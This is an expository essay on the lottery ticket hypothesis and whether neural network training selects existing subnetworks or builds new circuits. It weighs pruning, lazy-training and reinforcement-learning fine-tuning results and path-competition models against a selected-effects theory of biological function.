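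A newer method needs far fewer weights than edge-popup. In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) multiplied each frozen weight by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusted the gates, with a penalty for keeping them above 0. A Wide ResNet-50 reached 88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90.5 percent of its weights removed. Tsayag and Lindenbaum report that edge-popup reached the same accuracy with half removed. The method also worked on Swin-T, a Transformer for images. It reached 80 percent with half its weights, compared with 87 percent after ordinary training. These accuracies are modest, since ordinary training takes even ResNet-20, a much smaller network, to about 92 percent.

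### The strong lottery ticket hypothesis

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. They gave a rough argument for this. If q is the chance that any one subnetwork is good enough, and S is the number of subnetworks, then the chance that none is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a million and S is 10 million, this is about 1 in 22,000. However, the formula treats the subnetworks as independent, and most of them overlap.

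*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof of what is now called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis: for any smaller target network, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. The outputs of the subnetwork and the target differ by at most a chosen error, ε, for every input up to a certain size. The proof applies to networks of ordinary layers whose weights are not too large.

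The proof reconstructs the target one weight at a time. Where the target has a single connection, the random network has many two-step paths through an extra layer of units. This is why the random network must be twice as deep as the target. Each path multiplies its input by the product of two random weights, and the mask keeps a path whose product happens to be close to the target weight. (It actually needs two such paths, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, because the units output zero when their sum is negative.)

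Finding a close match this way takes a huge number of paths. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) calculated in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* that, for a target network with ten layers of 100 units and an error of 0.01, the first proof required up to 2 × 10¹⁵ extra units for each target weight. The proof therefore could not explain why the experiments worked with networks of ordinary size.

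### Adding random values together

The number falls dramatically if the mask can keep several paths and let their effects add up. Suppose the target weight is 0.37, and six paths multiply the input by these random values:

0.61, −0.48, 0.90, −0.25, 0.14, −0.77

The closest single value, 0.14, is off by 0.23. But if the mask keeps the paths with values 0.61 and −0.25, the next unit adds their effects and receives the input multiplied by 0.36, which reduces the error to 0.01.

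The subset-sum problem is to choose numbers from a set so that their sum is close to a target. Six values have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and each additional value doubles that number, so the gap between neighboring sums roughly halves. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a fixed number of extra values. If the mask could keep only one value, it would take about ten times as many values.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues used this idea in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) to show that the number of random values needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The table gives approximate numbers, using 1/ε for a single value and 3 × log₂(1/ε) for a sum, where the 3 comes from one of their experiments.

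| Error allowed (ε) | Random values needed to keep one | Random values needed to add several |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 40 |

Pensia and colleagues also proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, a random network with substantially fewer weights would not be enough. Orseau and colleagues independently found a similar solution. They built each target weight from smaller and smaller pieces, much as binary notation builds a number from halves, quarters and eighths. In their example, this reduced the number of extra units needed per weight from 2 × 10¹⁵ to 630, but they had to draw the random weights from an unusual distribution with many values near zero.

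Pensia and colleagues tested the idea on a network that recognized digits with 97.19 percent accuracy. They replaced each of its 397,000 weights with the sum of a subset of about 21 random values, and the accuracy stayed the same. But they had to train the network first, because the method can only approximate weights that are already known. Finding the sums then took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

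### Attention and whole units

These proofs did not cover attention, the part of a Transformer that compares the words in a text. To compare two words, it multiplies the numbers representing one by a "query" matrix and the other's by a "key" matrix, then combines the results. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) noticed that these two matrices can supply the two-step paths that the earlier proofs needed. They proved that a wide enough random attention mechanism contains an approximation of any attention mechanism with the same input size, with no extra layers needed.

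They extended the proof to whole Transformers without normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through a network. Large language models generally have these layers, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

The theorem also depends on removing individual weights. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) proved that if the mask must keep or remove whole units, the number of units the random network needs to approximate even a single target unit to within an error of ε grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. When the mask can remove individual weights, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

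Each unit they studied outputs zero until its weighted sum becomes positive, and then its output rises linearly. Its output therefore has one bend, whose position depends on the unit's incoming weights. To imitate the target, the kept units must together produce a bend in nearly the right place and cancel their other bends. Removing individual weights instead of whole units makes this easier because it also changes what each remaining unit computes.

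This matters for the claim that a trained circuit was present from the start, because a random network may contain all the weights needed for a fur detector without containing any unit that responds to fur. The theorem is strong evidence that suitable weights exist, but they form a detector only after the mask removes the other weights.

### Comparing a subnetwork with an antibody

The experiments clearly support premise 1. Before any weight is adjusted, a single random network contains some subnetworks that perform at chance and others that perform nearly as well as a trained network.

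As with antibodies, learning a mask is selection rather than instruction. The training examples explain why a weight of 0.61 stays in the network, but not why its value is 0.61. Ordinary training is different because it also changes the values.

However, an antibody can bind to its antigen while surrounded by other antibodies. A subnetwork inside a random network cannot act separately, because the other weights contribute to the same sums. In the example above, the six paths together multiply the input by 0.15, and the network multiplies it by 0.36 only after the mask removes four of them. The subnetwork therefore works before any weight is trained, but only once the mask has separated it from the rest of the network. A thing can last because of one of its effects only if it has that effect while its rivals are present.

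### Existence and search

The theorem does not imply that ordinary training searches for these subnetworks. Its proofs assume that the best mask can be chosen, but do not specify how. Pensia and colleagues' version also applies to every target network of a given size at once, so a random network that contains a good dog recognizer also contains approximations of networks for many other tasks. The existence of the dog recognizer therefore cannot explain why training produced a network that recognizes dogs.

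The target must also be smaller than the random network. In the main theorem, it has half as many layers and is several times narrower. The theorem therefore does not imply that a random network contains an approximation of its own trained version.

Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always find the best mask for a random three-layer network. Malach and colleagues show that such a method would also find the best two-layer network for any task, which those assumptions rule out. But this is a worst-case result, and methods that adjust weights face the same difficulty, yet often work well in practice. As Orseau and colleagues put it, "Pruning is as hard as learning." The difficulty therefore does not show that training works in some way other than selection.

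A more serious problem is that the search tries very few of the possible masks. Edge-popup uses one mask per step and takes about 39,000 steps with the CIFAR-10 settings, so it tries at most that many masks. The number of possible masks for Conv-6 has more than half a million digits. The algorithm never tried most of them, so the final mask did not beat them in any direct comparison.

Edge-popup can succeed anyway because gradient descent gives it information about each weight separately. The algorithm scores weights rather than subnetworks, so it most directly selects weights. A subnetwork combines the results of many such choices, and whether overlapping subnetworks can count as separate rivals is a further question.

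Researchers can also search for masks without using slopes. *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (2024) and *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) describe genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, typically by keeping a group of candidates, comparing them, and making altered copies of the better ones. If the candidates are masks, subnetworks compete and reproduce, so they might have functions even under the traditional selected-effects theory. But ordinary training does not keep a group of masks or copy them. The two papers also compared edge-popup with ordinary training on small problems, such as separating two groups of points, and edge-popup was clearly less accurate on average.

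Orseau and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradient descent may nevertheless work largely by pruning. It might first drive unhelpful weights toward zero, leaving a subnetwork close to a good solution, and then adjust the remaining weights. Edge-popup makes this more plausible because it raises a weight's score when ordinary training would move that weight away from zero, and lowers the score when training would move it toward zero. Slot machines also select large values more often as training proceeds. But in all these experiments the weights were frozen, so the network could improve only by selecting among them. Ordinary training can also change a weight's size or sign, so it could build a circuit that no mask would have found in the starting weights.

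## Does training choose a circuit or build one?

Premise 2 of the argument is that training keeps or strengthens some subnetworks and lets others weaken. The alternative is that training builds new circuits. Most training does some of both. How much it does of each depends on how far the weights move and whether the network starts from random values or from earlier training.

### Keeping some members or changing each one

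The biologist Richard Lewontin distinguished two ways for a group to change. A species can change because some of its members leave more offspring than others, even if no individual changes. A star cluster changes because each of its stars ages. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the distinction with a classroom in which every child reads at a third-grade level. The school may have admitted only children who could already read that well, or a teacher may have taught each child. Selective admission would explain why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not how any of them learned to read.

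Training a neural network is like teaching a child, in that a single network improves because it changes. Selection could still occur inside the network, just as a teacher might improve a child's reading by strengthening some habits and letting others fade. Premise 2 is about selection at this lower level.

Suppose two units respond to fur. Unit A's response is 0.6 higher for a picture of a dog than for one of a human, and unit B's is 0.1 higher. The network multiplies each response by an outgoing weight of 1 and adds the results, so the dog scores 0.7 higher. Training could raise this gap to 0.95 by changing A's outgoing weight to 1.5 and B's to 0.5. This would be sorting, because A gains influence and B loses it, while both respond to pictures as before. Training could also leave the outgoing weights alone and change B's incoming weights until B's own gap is 0.35. The total gap would again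 be 0.95, but training would have made B a better fur detector.

In general, the change in the output is the sum of two parts:

change in output = sum of (change in outgoing weight × old response) + sum of (new outgoing weight × change in response)

This decomposition has the same form as the Price equation, and its first part corresponds to selection. Gradient descent adjusts incoming and outgoing weights at the same time, so a single step usually contributes to both parts.

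### Lazy training and feature learning

In lazy training, every weight stays so close to its starting value that a linear approximation describes the network throughout:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) × φᵢ(x)

Here f(x, θ) is the network's output for the input x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ is the list of starting weights. The feature φᵢ(x) is the rate at which the output for x changes with weight i at the start of training. Random initialization fixes all these features, and training only determines how much of each to add.

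In feature learning, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves. The trained network can then respond to patterns that no mixture of the original features could capture well.

Whether a network trains lazily depends largely on how engineers scale its output. Suppose a network has n hidden units, and each unit multiplies the input by one weight and the result by a second, outgoing weight. Each weight starts at 1 or −1 at random. The network adds up the n results and divides the sum by either √n or n. The table shows roughly how far each weight must move, in one step along the slope, to raise the output by 1 when the input is 1.

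| Hidden units (n) | Change per weight, dividing by √n | Change per weight, dividing by n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

If the network divides by √n, a wide network can learn through tiny changes to a great many weights, and its features barely move. If it divides by n, each weight has less influence on the output and must change by half its size, however wide the network is. (The learning rate must also be larger.)

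Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach, who introduced the term "lazy training", showed that it depends more on the scale of a network's output than on width itself. Even a fairly small network can train lazily if its output is multiplied by a large enough number, because a slight change in the weights then changes the output a lot.

### Is reweighting selection?

In lazy training, the features stay the same and only their contributions to the output change. This resembles sorting, but simple statistical methods work the same way. Fitting a formula for house prices to floor area and number of windows gives each a coefficient and alters neither, and it would be odd to call that selection. Selection would at least require one feature's gain to affect another's prospects, so the question is whether features compete.

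The features also differ from the subnetworks in premise 2. Each feature is the effect that a small change in one weight would have on the network's output, so it depends on the other weights. Its coefficient starts at zero and may become negative, whereas a synapse that survives competition was already active. The subnetworks hardly change. In the million-unit example, every weight keeps at least 99.9 percent of its size, so no subnetwork fades. Premise 2 is therefore false of subnetworks in lazy training. It could be true of features, but only if giving a feature a larger coefficient counts as keeping it.

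In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) nevertheless proposed that these features were the right place to look for lottery tickets. He was responding to Daniel Kokotajlo's description, in which a random network contains a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and during training "that sub-network is reinforced and all other sub-networks are dampened". Kokotajlo's description is close to premise 2.

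Wentworth doubted that a random network contains a dog recognizer that training could select. He argued that the network would need something like a unit that already responds to dogs. Random networks may well contain units that detect edges, but there are far too many possible complex functions for a network to have a unit for most of them.

He illustrated the problem with a network that has many connections between every pair of units, with strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask could produce any total strength between any two units, and therefore any circuit with that number of units. Yet it seems wrong to say the unmasked network already contains anything useful, so choosing a mask can amount to designing a circuit.

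In Wentworth's alternative, the tickets are all the functions that the linear formula can produce from the starting features. This stock is fixed at initialization, and training picks a function from it that fits the data. But Garson's theory requires differential retention of actual things, and most of these functions are only possibilities. The stock contains them in the sense that a paint shop with three pigments contains every mixture of them, and a customer who orders a particular green has not caused it to outlast the others.

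The replies to *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* include a better defense of selection. Abram Demski argued that requiring a single dog-detecting unit is too strict, since gradient descent could easily find a useful combination of several units. Vaniver pointed out that each connection in a random network belongs to many subcircuits, some good and some bad, so its gradient roughly measures how much it contributes to the good ones relative to the bad ones.

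Vaniver's description fits gradient descent well, but under it training favors individual connections rather than subcircuits. If a connection belongs to one good subcircuit and one bad one, strengthening it changes both. A good subcircuit can gain as a whole only if enough of its connections have slopes that favor it.

### Which regime describes large models?

Vanessa Kosoy suggested testing Wentworth's proposal by comparing the best solution that the linear formula allows with the result of ordinary training. Chizat and his colleagues had already made a similar comparison with image-recognition networks, which were less accurate when trained lazily. Stanislav Fort and colleagues found in 2020 that the features of such networks change quickly during the first few passes through the data and more slowly afterwards. A linear approximation made after this period worked much better than one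 made at initialization.

The timing fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that heavily pruned image networks can match the full network only after some early training. It supports a mixed account in which training first builds useful features and then relies more on reweighting them.

Large language models also learn features during pretraining, the first stage of training, on a large body of text. A model represents each word fragment as a list of numbers that starts out random. During pretraining, related words come to have similar lists. Greg Yang and Edward Hu, in their work on how very wide networks can learn features, pointed out that purely lazy training would leave the lists almost as random as they began.

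Premise 2 is therefore only partly true of pretraining. Some connections grow and others fade, so there is differential retention of connections. But the units in a circuit may come to respond to different things as their incoming weights change. If a unit at first responds weakly to vertical edges and ends up detecting fur, the network has kept that unit throughout training, but it didn't start with a fur detector.

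A defender could reply that organisms also change while selection acts on them. A developing axon grows new branches as it competes but remains the same axon. This reply works well for a circuit that begins with a weak version of its eventual effect, such as the near misses that Bebchuk and Shavit found in small networks. It works less well for a circuit that gained its effect partway through training, because that effect cannot explain why the circuit survived until then.

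### Making a random subnetwork trainable

If training mainly selected subnetworks with especially good starting weights, an arbitrary subnetwork should be a poor substitute. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested a way to turn arbitrary subnetworks into good ones in *Dual Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022).

Bai and colleagues chose a mask at random before any training, then trained the full network with a gradually increasing penalty on the weights outside the mask. Once those weights were small enough to remove without much effect, they removed them and trained the remaining subnetwork by itself. On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they report performance comparable to that of winning tickets.

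The weights outside the mask shrank because the researchers penalized them, whether or not they were useful. The subnetwork survived because the researchers' random choice exempted it from the penalty, and it gained its ability from the training that followed. The weaker axons in Turney and Lichtman's experiments also succeeded after something else had removed their competitors.

The result doesn't rule out selection in ordinary training, because training could still select one subnetwork from several that would have worked. But it does make a subnetwork's good performance after training weaker evidence that its starting weights were good, because training can supply much of what a random subnetwork lacks.

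Shiwei Liu, Tianlong Chen and colleagues reported in 2022 that large networks could lose randomly chosen weights before training and still match the full network, provided each layer kept a suitable number. A randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 even outperformed the full version on ImageNet. The selection of weights to keep didn't depend on the data, so it contained no information about the task.

The signs of the weights are the best candidate for what winning tickets inherit from initialization. Zhou and colleagues found that a ticket in a small network could still train well without its original weight sizes if it kept its original signs. But training can change signs too. In 2024, Advait Gadhikar and Rebekka Burkholz studied a variant of iterative pruning that keeps the trained weights after each round instead of resetting them. It usually finds better sparse networks than the original method,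 which they attribute partly to its ability to flip signs early in training. They also found that it could train a range of masks well, including random ones.

A useful pattern of signs may therefore come partly from initialization and partly from training. The sign evidence supports premise 2 to the extent that training strengthens connections that already have the right sign. But when training changes a weight from −0.5 to 1.1, the connection goes from inhibitory to excitatory, which is hard to describe as keeping or strengthening the original.

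### Directed changes and blind trials

In the immune system, mutations change antibodies at random, and selection then favors those that bind well. A gradient update calculates how to change a weight instead of trying several values and keeping the best. In the earlier example of a network with one weight, an input of 2 and a correct output of 3, the computer calculated the slope and used it to move the weight from 0.5 to 1.3.

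A trial-and-error method might instead try 0.2 and 0.8. The loss would be 6.76 at 0.2 and 1.96 at 0.8, so it would keep 0.8 and try new values nearby. Over many such trials, the average change, weighted by how well each trial did, can approximate the slope, so the two methods may arrive at similar weights. But an etiological function depends on history, and only trial and error keeps a value because it did better than another that was tried.

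Gradient descent has more in common with neural construction as Hebb described it. For a single connection, simple versions of the two rules are:

- Hebbian change = learning rate × input × output
- gradient change = learning rate × 2 × input × (correct output − output)

The Hebbian and gradient rules both calculate a change from what is happening at the connection, without generating random variants. With the same learning rate of 0.1, the Hebbian rule moves the example's weight from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.98, 1.37 and 1.92. The weight passes the ideal value of 1.5 and keeps growing because the rule doesn't use the correct answer, whereas the gradient rule makes smaller changes as the error shrinks.

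*Learning and Selection* (2008) makes a related distinction between ways of acquiring beliefs. A gardener who tries different soils and tomato varieties, dropping the failures and modifying the successes, may be going through a selection process. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually is not, because they had no rival beliefs about the capital to eliminate. A gradient update is more like reading the answer in a book, because the error indicates which way to change each weight.

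The paper also describes the view that infants start with many possible concepts and that experience preserves some of them. It expresses doubt that this is selection, because nothing multiplies, but the lack of copying would not rule it out on Garson's theory.

Retention is also compatible with directed change. In Garson's octopus example, pain weakens the connection that led to an attack, and this weakening is not random. The change still counts as retention because the two connections already led to different actions and experience changed only their strengths. A gradient update can do the same to a connection whose sign and role stay fixed. An update that changes what a unit responds to is closer to instruction, because the training data then help to explain why the unit responds as it does, as well as why it survives.

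### Small changes to a trained language model

After pretraining a language model, engineers may fine-tune it on example answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Both start from a network that already has useful features, so they are a more promising place than pretraining to look for selection among existing abilities.

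*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Depending on the model, between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were effectively unchanged. Fine-tuning on example answers left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

They then returned to the earlier model and trained only the weights that had changed, freezing the rest. In tests of two training methods, this matched or exceeded the accuracy of full training, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its fully trained value. With one method, about 80 percent of the weights were bound to match because neither run had changed them. Since 90.5 percent of all weights agreed to within 0.00001, nearly half of the weights that had changed differed by more than that.

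These subnetworks are also different from winning tickets. If m is the mask and Δ is the list of changes, then:

- a winning ticket starts as m ⊙ θ₀, with every other weight at zero;
- the model after reinforcement learning is θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ, with every other weight still in use.

The mask marks the weights that training changed, and the weights outside it stayed the same. Calling the changed weights the "selected" subnetwork would therefore almost reverse the idea of retention.

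### Why so few weights appear to change

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run with 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical step in reinforcement learning changes a weight by about 0.000003, so the 16-bit weight would change only after roughly 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero slope at each step, but about 99 percent did not change after rounding. A more precise copy of the weights stores the small changes, which can add up.

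Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes tend to occur in the same places across runs. They compared five models trained by reinforcement learning from the same pretrained weights, with different data and methods. In one layer, any two runs shared 55 to 60 percent of the positions that either had changed, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance.

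This could suggest that all five runs found the same useful circuit. But Zhu and colleagues also rotated some of the pretrained weights without changing the network's outputs, and the extra overlap disappeared. Which weights change therefore depends on how the weights encode a computation, as well as on what the network computes. If encoding the same computation differently produces a different set of changed weights, that set is a poor candidate for a circuit.

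The size of the set also depends on the training method. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared plain gradient descent with AdamW, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight. On an 8-billion-weight model, AdamW changed 8.7 percent of the weights and plain gradient descent changed about 0.01 percent. The two trained models had almost identical average scores on one group of tests, at 55.6 and 55.8 percent.

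A small set chosen in advance can also be enough. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's own answers were to each weight, using a quantity called the Fisher information. They show that the average slope for weight i cannot exceed a limit:

|slope| ≤ strength of the training signal × √Fᵢ

Fᵢ is the Fisher information for that weight. If one weight's Fᵢ is 100 times smaller than another's, the limit on the slope is 10 times lower. Calculating Fᵢ uses no information about which answers will earn a reward.

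Zhang and colleagues picked the most sensitive 0.1 percent of the weights before reinforcement learning and trained only those. Mathematics performance improved 85 percent as much as it did when they trained every weight, and 99 percent as much when they trained the top 5 percent. Random sets of the same size did much worse, so pretraining had evidently made some weights much better to train than others. However, Zhang and colleagues note that more than one small set may support learning, so success with one set does not show that ordinary training selects it.

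### Good solutions near pretrained weights

The clearest case of selection in post-training comes from a method that doesn't use gradients. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, each with small random changes to its weights. They tested every copy on training problems, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by voting. For models with up to 8 billion weights, the method mostly matched or outperformed standard post-training with the same amount of computation.

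When Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes to a model on seven tasks, the changes that helped most with one task often made the model worse at others. In larger models, the changes varied more in which tasks they helped with, and a larger share of them improved performance.

Some of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-weight model gained 19 percentage points because it put correct answers in the required format, and 12.3 points because it solved problems it had previously got wrong. Voting also helped considerably, but it improved standard methods too.

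Random changes to a network without pretraining achieved almost nothing, which shows that pretraining supplied the variety on which this selection depends. Good solutions may still be close to the random starting weights, since gradient descent can find rare directions that random guesses miss. Similarly, in a smaller experiment with networks that predicted curves, nearby variants were useful after pretraining on many kinds of curve, but random changes to an untrained network had little effect on the shape of its predictions.

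Gan and Isola regard their results as consistent with the view that later training selects or sharpens abilities already latent in the pretrained model. Premise 2 is more plausible here than in pretraining, because much of what later training strengthens already exists. However, they tested whole networks as variants, so their method could at most give functions to whole networks. Standard reinforcement learning reaches similar accuracy by adjusting a single network, without producing thousands of variants and discarding most of them.

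## Do the parts of a network form a competing population?

Premise 3 is that subnetworks form a population. On Garson's revised definition, this requires them to affect one another through their use of a common resource. A biologist can count the axons that reach a muscle fiber, but it is harder to say what to count in a neural network.

### What counts as one member

Even ten weights allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks. The 1,023 that keep at least one weight form 522,753 pairs, and only 28,501 of those pairs (about 5 percent) consist of masks with no weights in common.

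This overlap makes masks poor candidates for members of a population. Training changes overlapping subnetworks together, so linkage (the share of possible pairs that affect each other's chances of persisting) is about 0.95, but the subnetworks are not rivals. Similarly, a football team and the same team without its goalkeeper mostly succeed or fail together, but they do not compete with each other.

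Counting only the subnetworks that do the task can still leave a great many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit in the network by removing everything else. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly, and on average each had about 536 possible interpretations as a series of simpler logical steps.

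Larger networks had more explanations of this kind, with the median rising from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed those layers' part of the task.

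Language models have a similar ambiguity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units in a model and set their activity to what it was during the first step alone. This often changed the model's preferred answer from the final one (Paris) to the intermediate one (France). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone.

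Circuits that do the same job can therefore coexist in a trained network. All 85 XOR circuits survived the same training run, so training did not select one over the others. But these experiments examined finished networks, and other parts may still have competed during training. Three kinds of part are more promising candidates for a competing population.

The first is a path, a route from an input to the output that passes through one unit in each layer. Paths usually overlap too, unless the network's layout keeps them apart. The XOR network has 18 paths and 18 weights (not counting biases), and each weight lies on two to six paths.

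Units are easier to separate. In a network with one hidden layer, each weight belongs to exactly one hidden unit, so the units do not overlap. A unit also remains identifiable throughout training, although what it responds to may change.

The third candidate is a frequency, a wave-like pattern spread over many weights. Frequencies matter in networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 59 numbers, from 0 to 58, the sum of 45 and 20 is 6, because the count starts again after 58. Trained networks often solve this task by arranging the numbers in circles. A circle of frequency *k* places the number *t* at this angle:

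angle = 360° × *k* × *t* / 59

At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. At frequency 2, each number is two places after the previous one, so neighbors on the circle differ by 30. There are 29 different circles, and a random set of weights contains a faint version of each.

Researchers can separate the frequencies mathematically and follow each one through training. But frequencies are not subnetworks in the sense used so far, because every weight contains a small part of every frequency and no mask can isolate one. If frequencies are the members of the population, the argument's premises must be about patterns of weights instead of subnetworks.

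### When parallel paths compete

A simple model shows when training makes parts compete. Suppose a network consists of separate paths whose strengths add up, and the correct total is 1. Path *i* multiplies its input by the same adjustable number, uᵢ, *k* times, so its strength is wᵢ = uᵢᵏ. The loss is:

loss = ½(1 − Σw)²

The slope of the loss for uᵢ is −k uᵢᵏ⁻¹(1 − Σw). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, uᵢ changes at the opposite of this rate. The path's strength changes k uᵢᵏ⁻¹ times as fast as uᵢ does, so:

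dwᵢ/dt = k² uᵢ²ᵏ⁻²(1 − Σw) = k² wᵢ^(2 − 2/k) (1 − Σw)

The last factor, 1 − Σw, is the remaining error. Each path can grow only while some error remains, and its growth reduces that error. This fits Garson's idea of a common resource fairly well, although the error is a difference between two numbers, not a substance like water or a growth factor.

The table shows what happens to two paths that start with strengths of 0.010 and 0.005.

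| Depth (k) | How growth depends on a path's strength | Final strength of stronger path | Final strength of weaker path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | In proportion | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | More than in proportion | 0.91 | 0.09 |

At depth 1, both paths gain the same amount, so the initial difference of 0.005 becomes negligible. At depth 2, they grow by the same percentage, so the stronger path stays twice as strong. At depth 3, the difference between 1/u₂ and 1/u₁ stays constant at about 1.21. The only strengths that keep this difference and add up to 1 are about 0.91 and 0.09.

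Linkage is 1 at all three depths, because either path would reach a strength of 1 if the other were missing. Yet at a depth of 1, there is hardly any selection. The paths are like two taps filling a bath, both of which shut off when the bath is full. If one tap is closed, more of the water comes from the other, but neither tap has an advantage. Parts can therefore share a limited resource and have the highest possible linkage without any differential retention. For one path to pull ahead, its growth must also increase more than proportionally with its strength.

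At a depth of 3, the stronger path gains most of its lead before the paths have much effect on each other:

| Stage | Stronger path | Weaker path | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.985 |
| Early | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.874 |
| Middle | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.433 |
| End | 0.911 | 0.089 | 0 |

Removing the stronger path at the start would immediately raise the weaker path's growth rate by only about 1 percent. The stronger path initially pulls ahead because it grows faster on its own. Later, it reduces the error enough to stop the weaker path from catching up.

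The paths' starting strengths matter too. If they start at 0.4 and 0.2, again with a depth of 3, they end at about 0.69 and 0.31, so the ratio between them rises only from 2 to about 2.2. The network's error is small at the start, which leaves little time for the lead to grow. This agrees with the earlier finding that lazy training, where weights hardly move, produces little differential retention.

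### Why weight decay matters

In the model so far, neither path fades. Even at a depth of 3, the weaker path ends about 18 times as strong as it began. Weight decay can make it disappear. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared u values, the equation becomes:

dwᵢ/dt = k² wᵢ^(2 − 2/k) (1 − Σw) − kλwᵢ

At a depth of 2, both paths still change by the same percentage at any moment, so the weaker path keeps a third of the total. At a depth of 3, the weaker path shrinks toward zero. Once the stronger path has settled, the remaining error is just large enough to balance that path's decay. The weaker path loses the same percentage to decay but gains a smaller percentage from the error. It shrinks even if λ is small, but more slowly.

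The weaker path dies out because the stronger path removes the error that would have offset the weaker path's decay. Weight decay alone does not create this dependence, because it shrinks each weight regardless of the others.

The model also predicts that removing the stronger path would make the error jump and could let the weaker path start growing again. With λ = 0.1, the weaker path would recover if its u were still above about 0.033, but below that it would keep fading even without a rival. Similarly, losing axons in Turney and Lichtman's experiment were more likely to return if they had not withdrawn far.

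### Parts that do different jobs

The paths in this model compete strongly because they do the same thing. More generally, suppose part *i* outputs hᵢ for each example, and the network multiplies each output by its weight wᵢ and adds up the results. With squared error, part *j* affects the growth of wᵢ only through the average product of hᵢ and hⱼ. If this average is zero, neither part affects the growth of the other's weight.

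Suppose three units respond to four pictures as follows:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average product is 0.25 for A and B, 0.25 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. Two of the three pairs interact, so linkage is 2/3. If B's weight increases, less error remains for A to reduce on picture 1 and for C to reduce on picture 3. Two units with a negative average product can instead help each other grow, because one unit's output creates error that the other can correct.

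In a real network, few of these averages are exactly zero. Garson's measure counts interacting pairs but ignores how strongly they interact, so a researcher would first have to choose a cutoff for how large an effect must be to count. Linkage would be close to 1 if every slight effect counted, and much lower if only large effects did.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how such interactions develop in networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first, all the units are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant unit changes independently, toward a pattern that would reduce the current error. The first to grow large becomes active. The active units then adjust together until they reduce the error as much as they can. After that, the remaining dormant units begin to change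 toward patterns that would reduce the error that is left.

Units interact only through this remaining error, as the paths do in the simple model. Kunin and colleagues proved that their description matches gradient flow in one simple kind of network as the starting weights approach zero. For other networks, the description is an approximation, which their experiments support.

A unit that loses one of these races may survive by learning a different pattern, whereas an axon that loses a muscle fiber has to leave it. When Kunin and colleagues applied their theory to a simplified Transformer, one attention head (a component that compares items in a sequence) learned the largest pattern in the data, and other heads then became active one at a time and learned smaller patterns. A losing unit's survival then depends on which patterns other units have already learned.

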